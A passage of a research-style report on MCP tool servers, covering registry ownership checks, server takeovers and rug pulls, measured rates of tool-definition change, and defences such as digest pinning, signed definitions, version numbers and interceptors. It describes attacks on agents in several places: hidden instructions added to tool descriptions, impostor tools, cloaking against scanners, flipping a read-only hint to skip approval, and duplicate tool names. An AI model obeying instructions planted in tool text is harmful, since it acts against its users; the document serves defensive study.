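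Other surveys found many more failures, but they counted different things. Sohail couldn't reach 9 of 29 servers listed in the official registry, but that sample is small and he counted some error messages as failures. His paper dates the measurements to June 2025, three months before the registry's earliest records, so the date is probably wrong. *Exposed by Design* reports that 193 of 464 servers found by scanning the internet had disappeared about three days later. Many of them seem to have been temporary deployments on shared hosting, which few people would have approved for lasting use.

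Missing source code is more common than a dead server. *Same Name, Different Server* reports that, of 17,190 servers whose registry entries linked to GitHub, 2,548 (15%) had links that no longer worked in August 2026. Some developers may have made their code private.

*State of the MCP Ecosystem* (2026), the AgentRank index's count of its own listings, found in March that 41.8% of about 25,700 projects had not changed in more than 180 days. Owners had formally archived only 1.4% of all the projects, so users of most inactive ones had no notice that the developer had stopped. But a small tool that works may not need changes. Popular servers also seem to be more actively developed. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 1,899 open-source servers, which found more development activity than in traditional open-source projects. That study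 filtered servers by popularity, so its result may not hold for obscure ones.

An old server isn't necessarily dangerous. *Same Name, Different Server* found serious security warnings about equally often in projects with and without a change in the previous 180 days, though its scanner was crude and only 56% of the warnings checked by hand were correct. The risk of a takeover depends more on whether the owner still controls the account, the package and the domain than on the server's age.

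### What the official registry verifies

The official MCP registry lets people publish only under names they can show they control. The naming scheme described in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-45781* implies that someone with the GitHub account `ada` can use names beginning `io.github.ada/`. To use a name based on a web domain, a publisher can put a file containing a public key on that domain. The registry fetches the file, according to a GCVE security advisory (2026), and the publisher proves that they hold the matching secret key.

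The registry's check shows that the publisher controlled the account or domain when they published the entry, but not that they are the same person who published the last one. If a publisher sells their account, the buyer passes the check. If their domain lapses, the new owner can replace the key file and pass too, while the old key stops working. A stranger who registers a deleted GitHub name might also pass if the registry checks only the name. GitHub gives every account a permanent number, so the registry could prevent this by checking the number too.

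The registry also checks that a package belongs to the name it appears under. A Docker image, for instance, must carry a label with the server's registry name. Before version 1.7.9, the registry software skipped this check if the image's host was too busy to reply. A publisher could then have listed somebody else's image under their own name, but couldn't have taken over the other person's name. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026) lists another flaw that comes closer to impersonation, in which a GitHub sign-in token meant for one copy of the registry software also worked on others.

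Even when these checks work, a change of address is hard to interpret. *Same Name, Different Server* compared successive registry entries for 8,900 servers and found that 370 had moved to a different host while keeping their names. Most were probably routine moves to a new hosting company, but nothing in the registry distinguishes such a move from a takeover.

### Notices, keys and waiting periods

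*Same Name, Different Server* recommends that clients ask for approval again when a server's host changes. This would not bother users much, because the 370 servers made only 441 such moves in at most eleven months, or about one for every 20 servers compared. But a lapsed domain, a stolen account or a break-in at the host would not trigger the prompt, because the address stays the same in all three cases.

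The registry could catch more changes of ownership by announcing when the GitHub account number or domain key behind a name changes. Some of these notices would come from honest publishers who had lost a key. The registry would send no notice if a seller handed over the whole account, and a thief would have no reason to disclose the theft.

A signing key helps when the new owner gets only the server's name. The buyer of an expired domain doesn't receive the old owner's key, so a client that remembers the key could refuse the new server. If the server itself is sold, the key would normally go to the buyer. If a hosting company keeps the key on the same machine as the server, an intruder on that machine could also use it.

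GitHub's 90-day wait gives catalogues time to remove links to a deleted account, but it does little if they never check. Permanently retiring the name is safer. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend this, and also recommend that marketplaces store fixed copies of what they list. A registry could also delay the first release after a known change of owner, to give reviewers time to compare it with the previous one. An attacker could get past this by publishing something harmless first, much as the new maintainer of `event-stream` did.

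Dead entries usually stay in the official registry. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found 19,099 server names there between 30 April and 28 July 2026, and 18,966 still had active entries at the end. Removing a server after one failed connection would be too hasty, since six of the 40 that Wang and colleagues couldn't reach in October responded in November. After repeated failures, the registry could hide the entry but keep its name reserved, because freeing the name would let an attacker claim it.

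Hiding an entry doesn't affect users who have already installed the server. Their clients will keep trying to connect to the old address until the users delete it from the configuration. Users should also cancel any keys or account access they gave the server, in case somebody else takes over the address.

### Why transfers should remain possible

A ban on transfers would leave many users worse off. Tarr had stopped using `event-stream` years before he gave it away, and without a new maintainer, nobody would have fixed its faults. Tool servers need upkeep too, because the services they connect to change and researchers keep finding security flaws.

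If the original developer can't pass on the name, a successor has to publish a copy under a new one. This has a security advantage, since each user must decide whether to trust the successor. But many users will never hear about the copy and will stay on the old version with its unfixed flaws.

An open handover could avoid much of this. The old owner would announce it, the new one would publish from their own account, and clients would ask users to approve the server again. Some users would leave, as many of Maddock's did. If the official procedure is too slow or drives away too many users, developers can share the account's password instead, and neither the registry nor the client will have any change to detect.

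## Why do honest servers change their tools, and how often?

Most changes to a tool list probably have nothing to do with an attack or a new owner. Developers add features, fix faults and reword descriptions that confuse models. If clients asked for approval after every change, nearly all the prompts would come from these honest changes, so whether re-approval is practical depends largely on how often they occur.

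MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026), a design note from the operator of a tool server, lists new tools, new inputs and better instructions as the usual contents of an update. Lane (2026), in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You*, argues that a tool description "is not documentation. It is input." A developer who rewrites one sentence of these instructions can change how every connected agent behaves, even if the tool's inputs and code stay the same.

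An honest update can also change the effect of an identical request. Kim and Kang compared two releases of GitHub's own tool server. A request to create a repository (a project's store of code) that gives only a name produces a public repository in version 1.3.0 and a private one in version 1.4.0. Similarly, a newer release of Microsoft's server for its Azure cloud service switches off public network access unless the request enables it. Both new defaults are safer, but somebody who relied on the old ones would need to know. The definitions changed too, so a client that compared them could have alerted the user.

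### The case for lists that change

Some developers want the tool list to depend on what the user is doing. A contributor to the Cursor forum request about list-changed notifications described three uses. A server can offer only a `login` tool at first, then add the user's own tools after they sign in. It can check what kind of project the user has opened and add suitable tools, such as tools for the web framework Rails. Or it can start with a single tool for finding out what is available and add the rest when the agent needs them.

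All three keep unneeded definitions out of the model's context, where each connected server's tool definitions take up space. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers from a random sample and found 2,766 tools. The median server had 8, but about one in twenty had 46 or more, and one had 300.

GitHub's server, for example, used to let users load tools only in groups. Someone who needed only a tool for reading files and a tool for reading pull requests had to load two groups containing 27 tools in total. GitHub found that loading 3 to 10 of the most-used tools instead of the default groups could cut context use by roughly 60–90%. It says a fuller context often means higher costs, slower responses and worse results.

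A short tool list also improves security. Trail of Bits showed that a tool's description can influence a model even if the model never calls the tool, so each definition left out of the context gives an attacker one fewer way to influence the model.

### The case for lists that stay the same

According to tianpan.co's *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session and Your Agent Called a Tool* (2026), clients are designed to treat the tool list as a contract that sets out the powers the user has granted, while servers are designed to treat it as a snapshot of whatever is available at that moment.

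A reviewer needs to know whether a server's list of tools is fixed. If it is, a company can read every definition once and know what it has approved. But if the list depends on the user's login, their project and the agent's earlier calls, the reviewer has to recreate each of those conditions to see all the tools.

Even slow changes make reviews go out of date. Bharti runs a commercial service that screens the descriptions in the official MCP registry. He found that 747 of the service's 18,543 current verdicts (4%) applied to descriptions that were no longer published. About half of these descriptions were already out of date when the service judged them, because it was reading an old copy of the registry.

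Stable tool lists also reduce the number of requests in large agent systems, where an agent may divide a job among helpers called subagents. Alexander points out that under the older rules every subagent had to fetch the list from every server, since the list might differ between sessions. With 20 subagents and 10 servers, that means 200 requests. If the subagents can share a copy of each list, they need only 10.

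The third argument is that agents should behave the same way tomorrow as they did in testing. Nathan Booker, however, suggested to Lane that developers can change tools for agents more freely than other software interfaces, because a model can reason about a change much as a person copes with a redesigned website. Lane agrees that an agent will probably manage if an input called `qty` becomes `quantity`, a change that would break an ordinary program. But he expects agents to cope worse than people with a new price, a lower usage limit or a lost permission. A person would complain to somebody, while an agent might keep retrying or quietly stop producing a result that someone depends on.

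In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents adapt to changes in their tools. They had a language model edit the tools on 123 servers to imitate real updates, then gave 12 models 201 tasks to complete on successive versions of the servers. GPT-5.4's task-completion score fell by 13.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. New and modified tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant tools or inputs made almost no difference. The edits were simulated, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the size of the decline may not apply to agents in use now. The fact that scores fell still counts against Booker's suggestion.

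Honest developers also lack a standard way to warn users about a coming change. MCP's maintainers must wait at least twelve months between marking a protocol feature as deprecated and removing it, and they must explain how to migrate. Lane found nothing similar for tools. A publisher can mark a whole server as deprecated in the registry, but can't mark an individual tool or say when the server will stop working. He searched 369 repositories of tool servers that companies had written for their own services, and only one README mentioned a planned shutdown.

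### What can replace a changing list

The July 2026 revision of MCP favoured stability by removing sessions and banning lists that change in response to other requests. Tools can still appear after a login, but the other uses need a different design.

For work that takes several steps, Alexander recommends explicit handles, which are identifiers that a server returns from one call and the model includes in later calls. The database server from his example can then offer a fixed list of tools, because `connect_database` returns a `connection_id` that `query` requires.

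Handles are also more flexible than sessions. Suppose several subagents are buying products for one order and need a shared basket but separate web browsers. If they share a session, they also have to share the browser, and if they use separate sessions, each gets a separate basket. With handles, they can share a `basket_id` and use different browser identifiers.

Madabhushi (2026), in *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?*, gives another reason to change a tool: explicit inputs can help users see what they are approving. In the older design, a shop's `checkout` tool might take no inputs, because the server remembered which basket belonged to the session. A user asked to approve the call couldn't see what they were about to buy. If the tool requires a `cartId`, the prompt can at least show which basket is involved. An identifier such as `cart_456` means little to a person,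 so Madabhushi recommends that servers also return a readable name, such as "Office supplies". The server must still check that the basket belongs to the user, because identifiers end up in chat histories where other people may find them.

Users can also choose their own tools. GitHub lets them name individual tools in the configuration of its hosted server or in the launch command of its local one. Two users may then receive different lists, but each list depends on the user's choice, not on what the agent did earlier.

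Tool search moves the selection of tools into the client, which fetches the whole list but loads only the definitions that match the model's search. Claude Code does this by default. A reviewer can check the complete list while the context stays small. The software company StackOne points out that caching alone doesn't keep the context small, because a saved copy of a long list takes up as much space as a fresh one.

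Search has its own weakness because it ranks tools by text their developers wrote. Chen and colleagues, who developed the ProbeID test calls, added impostor tools that copied the descriptions of genuine ones. Search methods that relied on descriptions did little better than picking at random between the genuine tool and its impostors.

Many servers have not yet adopted the July revision. In November, Wang and colleagues could tell without logging in which protocol versions 549 of their 1,000 sampled servers supported. Of these, 400 (73%) responded only to the older protocol, 123 to both, and 26 only to the new one. Adoption is also slow. Of the 422 servers that had responded only to the older protocol in October and could still be classified a month later, 27 had added the new one, and 16 of those shared a single domain. Clients will therefore keep encountering servers that may legitimately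 change their lists after a tool call.

The servers that support the new protocol seem fairly consistent in the tools they offer to different kinds of client. They could vary them, because clients now declare their capabilities with each request. Wang and colleagues requested each server's tool list twice, declaring different capabilities each time. All 108 servers that answered both requests returned the same tool names both times, but the researchers didn't compare the descriptions.

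### Bharti's count of registry changes

Bharti's study of the official registry provides the most detailed record of how servers change over time. His system copied the registry every four hours and kept the copy whenever something had changed. This gave 120 observations over 88.6 days, ending on 28 July 2026. They cover 19,099 servers, although the registry had only 3,510 active entries at the start and 18,966 at the end. For each server, Bharti computed one digest of the whole entry and another of its description, then checked when each digest changed.

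| Period | Entries that changed in any way | Descriptions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The 30-day figures are the most reliable. They are averages over 60 overlapping periods, and three periods that didn't overlap gave similar results for whole entries (11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%). The 89-day figures come from only nine overlapping periods, all starting in the study's first days, when the registry was much smaller. A changed entry may differ only in its version number. Bharti did not judge whether any change was malicious, but presumably almost all were routine.

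A small group of servers made most of the changes. Among the 18,748 servers that Bharti could compare at least ten times, 75% never changed. The most active 5% made 61% of the changes, and the most active 1% made 27%. New servers changed especially often. One group that he followed from its arrival made 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week and 6.9 in the tenth.

This concentration explains why a simple calculation gives a badly wrong answer. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. If every entry had that chance of changing each day, whatever had happened before, the share that changed at least once in 30 days would be

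1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 0.358

or 35.8%, three times the share Bharti measured. The calculation fails because the same servers keep changing. Imagine 100 servers, one of which publishes a new version every day while the other 99 never change. The daily rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that 26 servers will have changed after 30 days, but the true number is one. The registry is a milder case, in which only 4,652 servers made all 15,805 recorded changes.

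Rechecking only the servers that change often would have missed most of the changes in Bharti's data. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past description changes would have caught only about 20% of the existing servers whose descriptions changed next. Few servers had changed their descriptions before, so there was little history to use. The method also misses newly added servers, which accounted for roughly half of those that changed. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its digest changes and regularly checking the whole registry.

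### Registry descriptions and live tool definitions

The main limitation of Bharti's study is that he did not observe any live tool definitions. The registry's description field covers the whole server in at most 100 characters, so a developer can rewrite every tool without changing the description, and vice versa.

The 3.3% figure could therefore overestimate or underestimate the share of servers that change their tool definitions. An underestimate seems more likely, because most servers have several tools, each with its own description and inputs that could change. One hint about the tools comes from the roughly 861 blurbs that state how many the server offers. Bharti recorded 248 increases in that number and 17 decreases.

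Liu and colleagues studied changes closer to the definitions that models read. They collected 9,273 releases of 515 local servers published on npm and compared the tools in successive releases. By the latest release, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. The most common changes were rewritten tool descriptions and new tools. On hosted servers in Smithery's catalogue, changes to individual inputs were more prominent.

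Those percentages cover each server's whole published history, an average of 18 releases, so they aren't directly comparable with Bharti's much lower ones. Liu and colleagues don't state how long those histories lasted, so the figures can't be converted into a monthly rate. The study included only servers that the researchers could get running. A user who stays on one release of a local server receives none of these changes.

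*Same Name, Different Server* covers up to eleven months of the official registry's history. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 36.4% had changed their description, and 51.1% had changed at least one of their description, packages or web addresses. Most servers had published only one version, so only about 15% of all 21,643 servers had changed their description. At least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they were first published, which fits Bharti's finding about new servers. But this study also relied on registry entries, not live definitions.

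Login requirements make live tool definitions harder to study, so researchers may know least about the servers that companies rely on most. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* notes that many of the most popular servers connect to services that need authorisation, which hinders automated analysis. In November, Wang and colleagues could not classify 275 of their 1,000 servers because those servers required a login.

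### A rough estimate for 200 servers

If a company's 200 approved servers changed at the rates Bharti measured, about 24 of their registry entries and 7 of their descriptions would change in 30 days. Some would change more than once, so the total number of changes would be higher.

| | Servers with at least one change | Separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of the entry | 24 | about 88 |
| Description | 7 | about 14 |

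The figures in the right-hand column are Bharti's daily rates (1.465% for entries and about 0.24% for descriptions) multiplied by 200 servers and 30 days. They show how many prompts a client would produce if it prompted the user after every change. The left-hand column shows the workload for an administrator who reviewed everything once a month. If changes were as concentrated as in the registry, ten of the 200 servers would cause about 61% of the prompts. The company could avoid many of them by updating those ten servers less often, where it controls the updates.

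At the same rates, an individual with five servers would see a changed description on one of them about every six months. By comparison, Akanji and colleagues' Android app sent a notification about every four days on one phone.

Re-approval would be a small burden for most people if live tool definitions changed about as often as registry descriptions, but nobody has shown that they do. Servers in the random sample averaged 14 tools each, so 200 servers would offer about 2,800 tools. If 2% of those tools changed in a month (a figure chosen only for illustration), an administrator who approved tools one by one would face 56 decisions. Grouping the changes by server would reduce the number of prompts but not the amount of text to read.

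The company's servers may also change more or less often than the registry average. The company has probably had many of them for longer than a few weeks, and older servers change less. But a business is also likely to use many servers that need an API key. Liu and colleagues excluded these from their tests of agents, and they note that such servers usually receive more frequent updates because companies maintain them.

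Client vendors could replace these guesses with a measurement. Their programs already receive the live definitions, including those behind a login. Vendors could collect digests of these for a month from users who opt in, then count how many prompts a re-approval rule would cause.

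## How far do pinning, signing and version numbers help?

A client can ask for re-approval only if it detects that a definition has changed. It can detect changes without the server's help by pinning the definition, which means recording exactly what the user approved and refusing or flagging anything else. Several proposals would also have servers send signatures, digests or version numbers with their tools. These give the client more information, but much of it comes from the server that the client is checking.

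### The pinning algorithm

1. The client sends `tools/list` and collects the whole response.
2. It selects the fields of each definition that it wants to protect and rewrites them in a canonical form, a standard layout that is always the same for the same data.
3. It computes a digest of the canonical text.
4. When the user approves the tool, the client stores the digest with the tool's name and the server's identity.
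5. Each time it fetches the list again, it computes new digests and compares them with the stored ones before the model sees any of the text.
6. If a digest matches, the client passes the definition to the model. If it differs, or the tool has no stored digest, the client withholds the definition and either asks the user or blocks the tool.

The client should also store the approved text, because a digest can reveal that something has changed but not what.

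The canonical form matters because JSON allows many ways of writing the same data. Suppose the library server sends this shortened definition on Monday:

```json
{"name": "library_hours",
 "description": "Look up when a library branch is open.",
 "inputSchema": {"type": "object", "properties": {"branch": {"type": "string"}}}}
```

On Tuesday, after an update to the server's software, the same fields arrive in a different order:

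```json
{"inputSchema": {"properties": {"branch": {"type": "string"}}, "type": "object"},
 "description": "Look up when a library branch is open.",
 "name": "library_hours"}
```

A digest of the raw text would change, and the user would get a pointless prompt. If the client first sorts the keys alphabetically at every level and removes the spaces around them, both versions become:

```json
{"description":"Look up when a library branch is open.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"branch":{"type":"string"}},"type":"object"},"name":"library_hours"}
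```

The canonical text is identical on both days, so the digest is too. On Wednesday the developer adds the sentence "Always check the central branch as well" to the description. This changes the canonical text and produces a completely different digest. By comparing digests, the client can detect that the user hasn't approved the new text, but not whether the added sentence is harmless.

Spinov, in *MCP Tool Drift*, tried the method with a program of about 40 lines. The digest of his sample tool `read_file` began with `c0a76d25` both before and after he reordered its keys. When he added a hidden instruction to the description, the program reported a changed tool and returned an error code that can stop an automated build. It also detected a new input and an extra tool. He used made-up definitions rather than a live server, so his test doesn't show how many false alarms the program would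 raise in daily use.

Sorting keys doesn't remove every meaningless difference. Spinov's program treats a list in a new order as a change, so it would flag a server that shuffled the names of a tool's required inputs. More seriously, it stores digests by tool name, so if a hostile server lists two tools called `library_hours`, the program checks only the second. Spinov recommends treating any tool list with duplicate names as suspect.

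A JSON object can also contain the same key twice, and programs differ in which copy they use. A checker might read a harmless `description` while the client passes a malicious one to the model. The safest approach is to compute the digest from the data the client is about to give the model, not from a separate parse of the server's response.

### Which fields the digest should cover

A digest protects only the fields that go into it. *PLAN — P56b Tool Definition Digest Binding (Q2 2026)* (2026), a design document for the open-source agent evaluation program Assay, describes how Assay attaches a digest to the record of each decision to allow or deny a tool, so that a reviewer can tell which definition the decision concerned. `mcp-context-protector`, a program that sits between a client and its servers, instead compares definitions to block unapproved changes, according to Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector*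 documentation.

| Field | Spinov's program | Assay's digest | Trail of Bits' program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name, description and inputs | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Title, annotations and output schema | Left out | Left out | Not listed |
| The server's general instructions | Left out | Left out | Covered |

Spinov says he would first attack the gap left by his omissions. An attacker could leave the description unchanged and put an instruction in the title, which may appear on the approval screen or reach the model. The output schema, which defines the format of a tool's results, can also contain descriptive text.

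Annotations can matter even if the model never reads them. Suppose a company lets all read-only tools run automatically, and its client identifies them by the server's `readOnlyHint`. The library server changes the hint on `cancel_fine` from `false` to `true`. If the digest leaves out annotations, it still matches, and the tool can now run without an approval prompt.

Including every field in the digest can also create noise, because servers can attach a `_meta` field for miscellaneous data. If that field holds a timestamp or request number, the digest will change every time. Assay's code avoids this by keeping only a short list of fields, and one of its tests confirms that it drops annotations.

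A sensible rule is to cover every field that the client shows to the user, passes to the model or uses to make a decision. The client's developers know which fields those are, but someone writing a separate checking program has to guess, and the client's next update may make that guess wrong.

### Pinning in a scanner

Invariant Labs' scanner `mcp-scan` is now Agent Scan, a product of the security company Snyk. The old package installs the new one, according to Rubinlake's *Agent Scan*. When Snyk first released the scanner under its new name, it listed detecting rug pulls by hashing tools (computing digests of them) as a feature.

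The scanner finds the configuration files of Cursor, Claude Code and other clients, connects to the servers listed there, and retrieves their definitions. Users can run it by hand, or a company can schedule it to run regularly and report to a central location. It also checks for malicious text by sending tool names and descriptions to Snyk.

A periodic scan can reveal a changed definition, but perhaps only after the model has read it. If the scan runs on Monday morning and the server changes a tool on Monday afternoon, the user is exposed until the next scan. The scanner also makes its own connection, so a server can use cloaking to show it the original definition while sending the user's client the changed one.

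Scanning a local server can itself cause harm, because the scanner has to start the server to get its tool definitions, and a malicious program can act as soon as it starts. Snyk's scanner therefore shows the user each command and asks for consent before running it, and Snyk recommends a sandbox for unfamiliar servers. The command Snyk suggests for running the scanner ends in `@latest`, so users who copy it accept each new release of the scanner without reviewing it.

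### Pinning between the client and the server

A program that relays all messages between the client and the server can check a tool definition before the model reads it. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) introduced `mcp-context-protector`, a wrapper that does this. The client starts the wrapper instead of the server, and the wrapper connects to the server. Neither the client nor the server needs modification.

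At first the wrapper hides everything from the client, including the tool descriptions. The user opens a separate command-line program, reads the server's instructions, tools and inputs, and approves them. The wrapper saves what the user approved. If a tool changes or a new one appears, the wrapper hides it until the user approves it. If the server's general instructions change, the wrapper blocks the whole server, since those instructions can affect every tool.

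This would have stopped the WhatsApp demonstration, because the second description of `get_fact_of_the_day` would never have reached the model. The wrapper also identifies each server by its exact launch command or web address and ignores its name in the configuration, so a colleague who changed the command under an approved name, as in the MCPoison attack on Cursor, would trigger a new review. But someone who can edit the configuration might also remove the wrapper from the command. The wrapper can add itself automatically to the configurations of popular clients, but it doesn't look for configuration files inside software projects, where MCPoison began.

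Trail of Bits writes that a changed configuration can't bring new text into the model's context without manual approval. That holds only if the wrapper also checks or removes titles and annotations, which its documentation doesn't list among the fields it compares. The documentation mentions a check when the wrapper connects and another when a list-changed notification arrives. A hostile server may not send that notification, so the wrapper would also have to check every later list or keep supplying the one it had already checked.

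A gateway can pin tools for a whole company. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design record for one gateway, describes a central list of approved digests. When a tool's digest isn't on the list, an administrator sees it as pending and approves or rejects it. Each company chooses whether the gateway only records mismatches, warns about them, or blocks the tool. By May, the developers had finished the parts that compute and check digests.

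### Accepting the first version or approving it

A pinning program needs a first version of a tool's definition to compare later versions with. It can store whatever the server sends at first contact, or wait for somebody to approve it. Both are forms of trust on first use, since neither relies on outside proof, but only the second requires somebody to decide whether to accept the definition.

MCP Hangar's developers considered automatically accepting the first definition the software sees, but rejected this as a security risk. Suppose a company installs pinning software on 500 laptops in June, but one of its tool servers turned malicious in May. With automatic acceptance, all 500 laptops would store the malicious definition as the approved one. They would then raise an alarm if the server's developer removed the malicious text.

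Automatic acceptance is also dangerous if it covers new tools on a server the user already has. An attacker could leave `library_hours` untouched and add `library_hours_2` with a malicious description, and the client would accept the new tool as a first version. If the client deletes its records of withdrawn tools, the attacker could remove `library_hours` and bring it back a day later with a new description.

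Explicit approval avoids these problems only if somebody reads the definitions, and most people won't do that for a server with 300 tools. A company could start by accepting the current definitions automatically and using them only to measure how often tools change. An administrator could then review the definitions of tools that can send or delete data. Until that review, the company would be alerted to later changes but wouldn't know whether the original definitions were safe.

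### ETDI's signed definitions

The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), the scheme by Bhatt and colleagues that ties approval to a version and a digest, also has developers sign their tools. A digital signature uses two matching keys. The developer signs with a private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the text hasn't changed since then. ETDI works as follows:

1. The developer creates the two keys and makes the public one available to clients, for example through a key registry or with the client software.
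2. The developer writes a definition that includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs, then signs all of it.
3. The client fetches the definition and checks the signature. It can hide, block or warn about a tool whose signature is missing or wrong.
4. The client shows the user the tool and its permissions, and stores the approved version.
5. To change the tool, the developer must publish and sign a new version, and the client asks the user again.

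Published versions are not supposed to change. A developer can still sign two different texts as version 1.2, but a client that has stored a digest of the first will detect the second.

A fuller version of the scheme uses OAuth, a common standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. OAuth calls these permissions scopes. A calendar tool might have a scope for reading events but none for deleting them. Under ETDI, an identity provider that the client trusts issues a signed token naming the tool, its version and its scopes. If the developer wants more scopes, the tool needs a new token and the user's approval. The identity provider can also cancel a token after a break-in, whereas a bare signing key is harder to cancel once thousands of clients have stored it.

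Bhatt and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about which changes need a new version. They first require one for any change to the definition, but later mention only "security-relevant aspects" such as permissions and inputs, which seems to leave out a rewritten description. Their sample code applies the stricter rule by comparing a digest of the whole definition.

A larger gap is that ETDI could miss Bhatt and colleagues' own example of a rug pull. In it, a tool that changes the desktop wallpaper later starts uploading financial documents, but keeps its name and version number so that the user won't be asked to approve it again. If the definition also stays the same, the signature remains valid and the digest still matches, so ETDI wouldn't trigger a new approval. They suggest adding a digest of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the answers it returns.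 This would reveal a change in the contract, but the wallpaper tool could upload documents without changing its contract.

Limits on the tool's access would help more, if something enforced them. Bhatt and colleagues propose a policy engine, a separate program that approves or refuses each call according to the tool, the data and circumstances such as the time of day. It could also restrict which tools may call which others. But that restriction wouldn't have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because the attacker's tool made no calls and influenced the agent only through its description.

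Bhatt and colleagues link to an ETDI prototype, a modified version of MCP's Python development kit, but report no experiments with attacks, delays or users. Their argument that ETDI would stop rug pulls is based only on its design.

### Three proposals for MCP

Three Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs) would add some of these mechanisms to MCP itself. In March, MCProspero listed two of them, SEP-1575 and SEP-1766, as active.

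According to MCP Hangar, SEP-1766 was still an open proposal on 1 May and would require each server to publish a digest for every tool, computed with the standard SHA-256 method, so that clients could detect changes and pin versions.

A client that trusted the published digest would be easy to fool, because the library server could send a malicious description with the old digest, which would match the client's stored copy. To detect the change, the client has to compute the digest itself from the definition it received and compare the result with its stored copy, so it doesn't need the server's digest.

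Published digests would still have some uses. If every program used the same canonical form and fields, a client could compare its result with one from a registry, a public log or a colleague's machine. MCP doesn't yet have a common form, so Spinov's program and Assay's would produce different digests for the same tool. (Assay renames one of the fields, for a start.)

SEP-1575 proposes semantic versions for tools, which have three numbers, as in 2.1.0. Developers raise the first for changes that break existing uses, the second for compatible additions, and the third for small fixes. Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility* (2026) describes related draft guidance for MCP, which would have developers raise the first number when they make a breaking change to a tool's inputs.

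Version numbers measure compatibility, which is a poor guide to danger. In one of Spinov's samples, `read_file` gains an optional input, `post_to`, for a web address that should also receive the file's contents. Old calls still work, so a developer could honestly label this a compatible addition. A client that automatically accepted such additions would give the model a new way to send files to strangers. Rewriting a tool's description doesn't break existing calls either.

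Version numbers can also be wrong by accident. Vaughan mentions a server that reported version 1.0.0 while its package was at 0.6.25. He cites a registry rule against changing a server's behaviour without raising its version, but the official registry doesn't store tool definitions, so it can't check most changes.

Versions are more useful for managing honest updates. GitLab's *Establish a versioning system for MCP tools* describes a plan to support the current and previous versions of GitLab's tools, so an administrator could keep using the approved version while reviewing the next. Administrators of company ChatGPT accounts have no such overlap if a server stops accepting the old inputs, because their frozen definitions immediately stop working.

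MCProspero's server uses versions to detect an outdated client, then uses the result of a tool call to tell the model about the change. When only the instructions have changed, the model adopts them silently: "The user never knows." This solves a problem for an honest developer whose users have old instructions. But the new instructions reach the model outside `tools/list`, and a client that pins definitions wouldn't look for them there.

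SEP-1763 concerns interceptors, programs that inspect or alter MCP messages between client and server. Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter* defines two types: validators, which pass or fail a message, and mutators, which change it, for instance by removing personal data. A validator for `tools/list` responses could run the pinning algorithm.

The proposal's common interface is meant to save developers from rebuilding the same checks for every gateway and client. A company could write one pinning validator and use it in several places. In conference slides, Bloomberg (2026) points to existing systems with a similar role, including Claude Code's hooks and OpenAI's guardrails.

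Such a validator could still let unapproved definitions reach the model in two ways. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026), incoming messages pass through validators before mutators, so a mutator could change a tool's description after the pinning check. The draft also has a `failOpen` setting, which lets messages through when an interceptor stops working. This keeps agents running during a fault, but if the pinning validator fails, unchecked definitions can reach the model.

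The original proposal dates from November 2025. A revised draft replaced it in April 2026, the same month MCP set up a working group on interceptors. The group's charter lists the proposal as a draft with no target date. Developers have begun writing versions in Go and C#. The Go version, *MCP Interceptors* (2026), needed a modified copy of MCP's development kit because the standard one lacked the necessary messages.

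### Four kinds of change

The table shows what a client would learn from each method. The definition's text changes in the first three columns, while in the last the operator of a hosted server changes only the code.

| Method | Honest update | Malicious author | Stolen publishing account | New code, same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning in the client | Flags the change | Flags the change | Flags the change | Nothing to flag |
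| Signature | Valid | Valid | Invalid, unless the thief has the key | Valid |
| Digest from the server | Matches the new text | Matches if the author updates it | Matches if the thief updates it | Unchanged |
| Version number | Usually higher | Whatever the author writes | Whatever the thief writes | Whatever the operator writes |

An interceptor has no row because its result depends on the check it runs.

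Pinning flags the honest update and both attacks in the same way. It guarantees that someone can review the change, but that person must still judge whether it is malicious.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the signing key signed the definition's text. If a thief gets into the developer's publishing account but not the computer that holds the key, the thief's new definition will have no valid signature, and the client can reject it without asking anybody. If the developer stores the key in the publishing account, the thief can sign the new definition too.

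A signature doesn't show whether a developer is honest, because a malicious developer can also sign with their own key. A client that accepted every correctly signed update would spare users many prompts, but it would also let through a rug pull by the tool's author. Spinov considers tying re-approval to a signature but doesn't settle the matter. Doing so may be reasonable for a large supplier that the company already depends on, but an unknown developer's signature proves little more than that the same developer wrote both versions.

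Signatures would also help after an attack. Suppose a server sends one customer a malicious definition and everyone else a harmless one. If the customer's client kept the signed copy, the customer could prove to a registry that it was signed with the developer's key. The developer could deny an unsigned copy much more easily.

Pinning the package as well would cover much of the last column for a local server, but not for a hosted one.

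### Cost, adoption and repeated prompts

Computing a digest of a few hundred words takes almost no time, so most of the work of pinning is reviewing changes. ETDI takes more work, because developers have to protect their keys and client vendors have to build the checks. A remote policy engine also delays each call. Bhatt and colleagues suggest storing keys and some policy decisions locally to reduce the delay, but they don't measure it. A company could reserve signatures and policy checks for tools that can send money or delete records, and use plain pinning for the rest.

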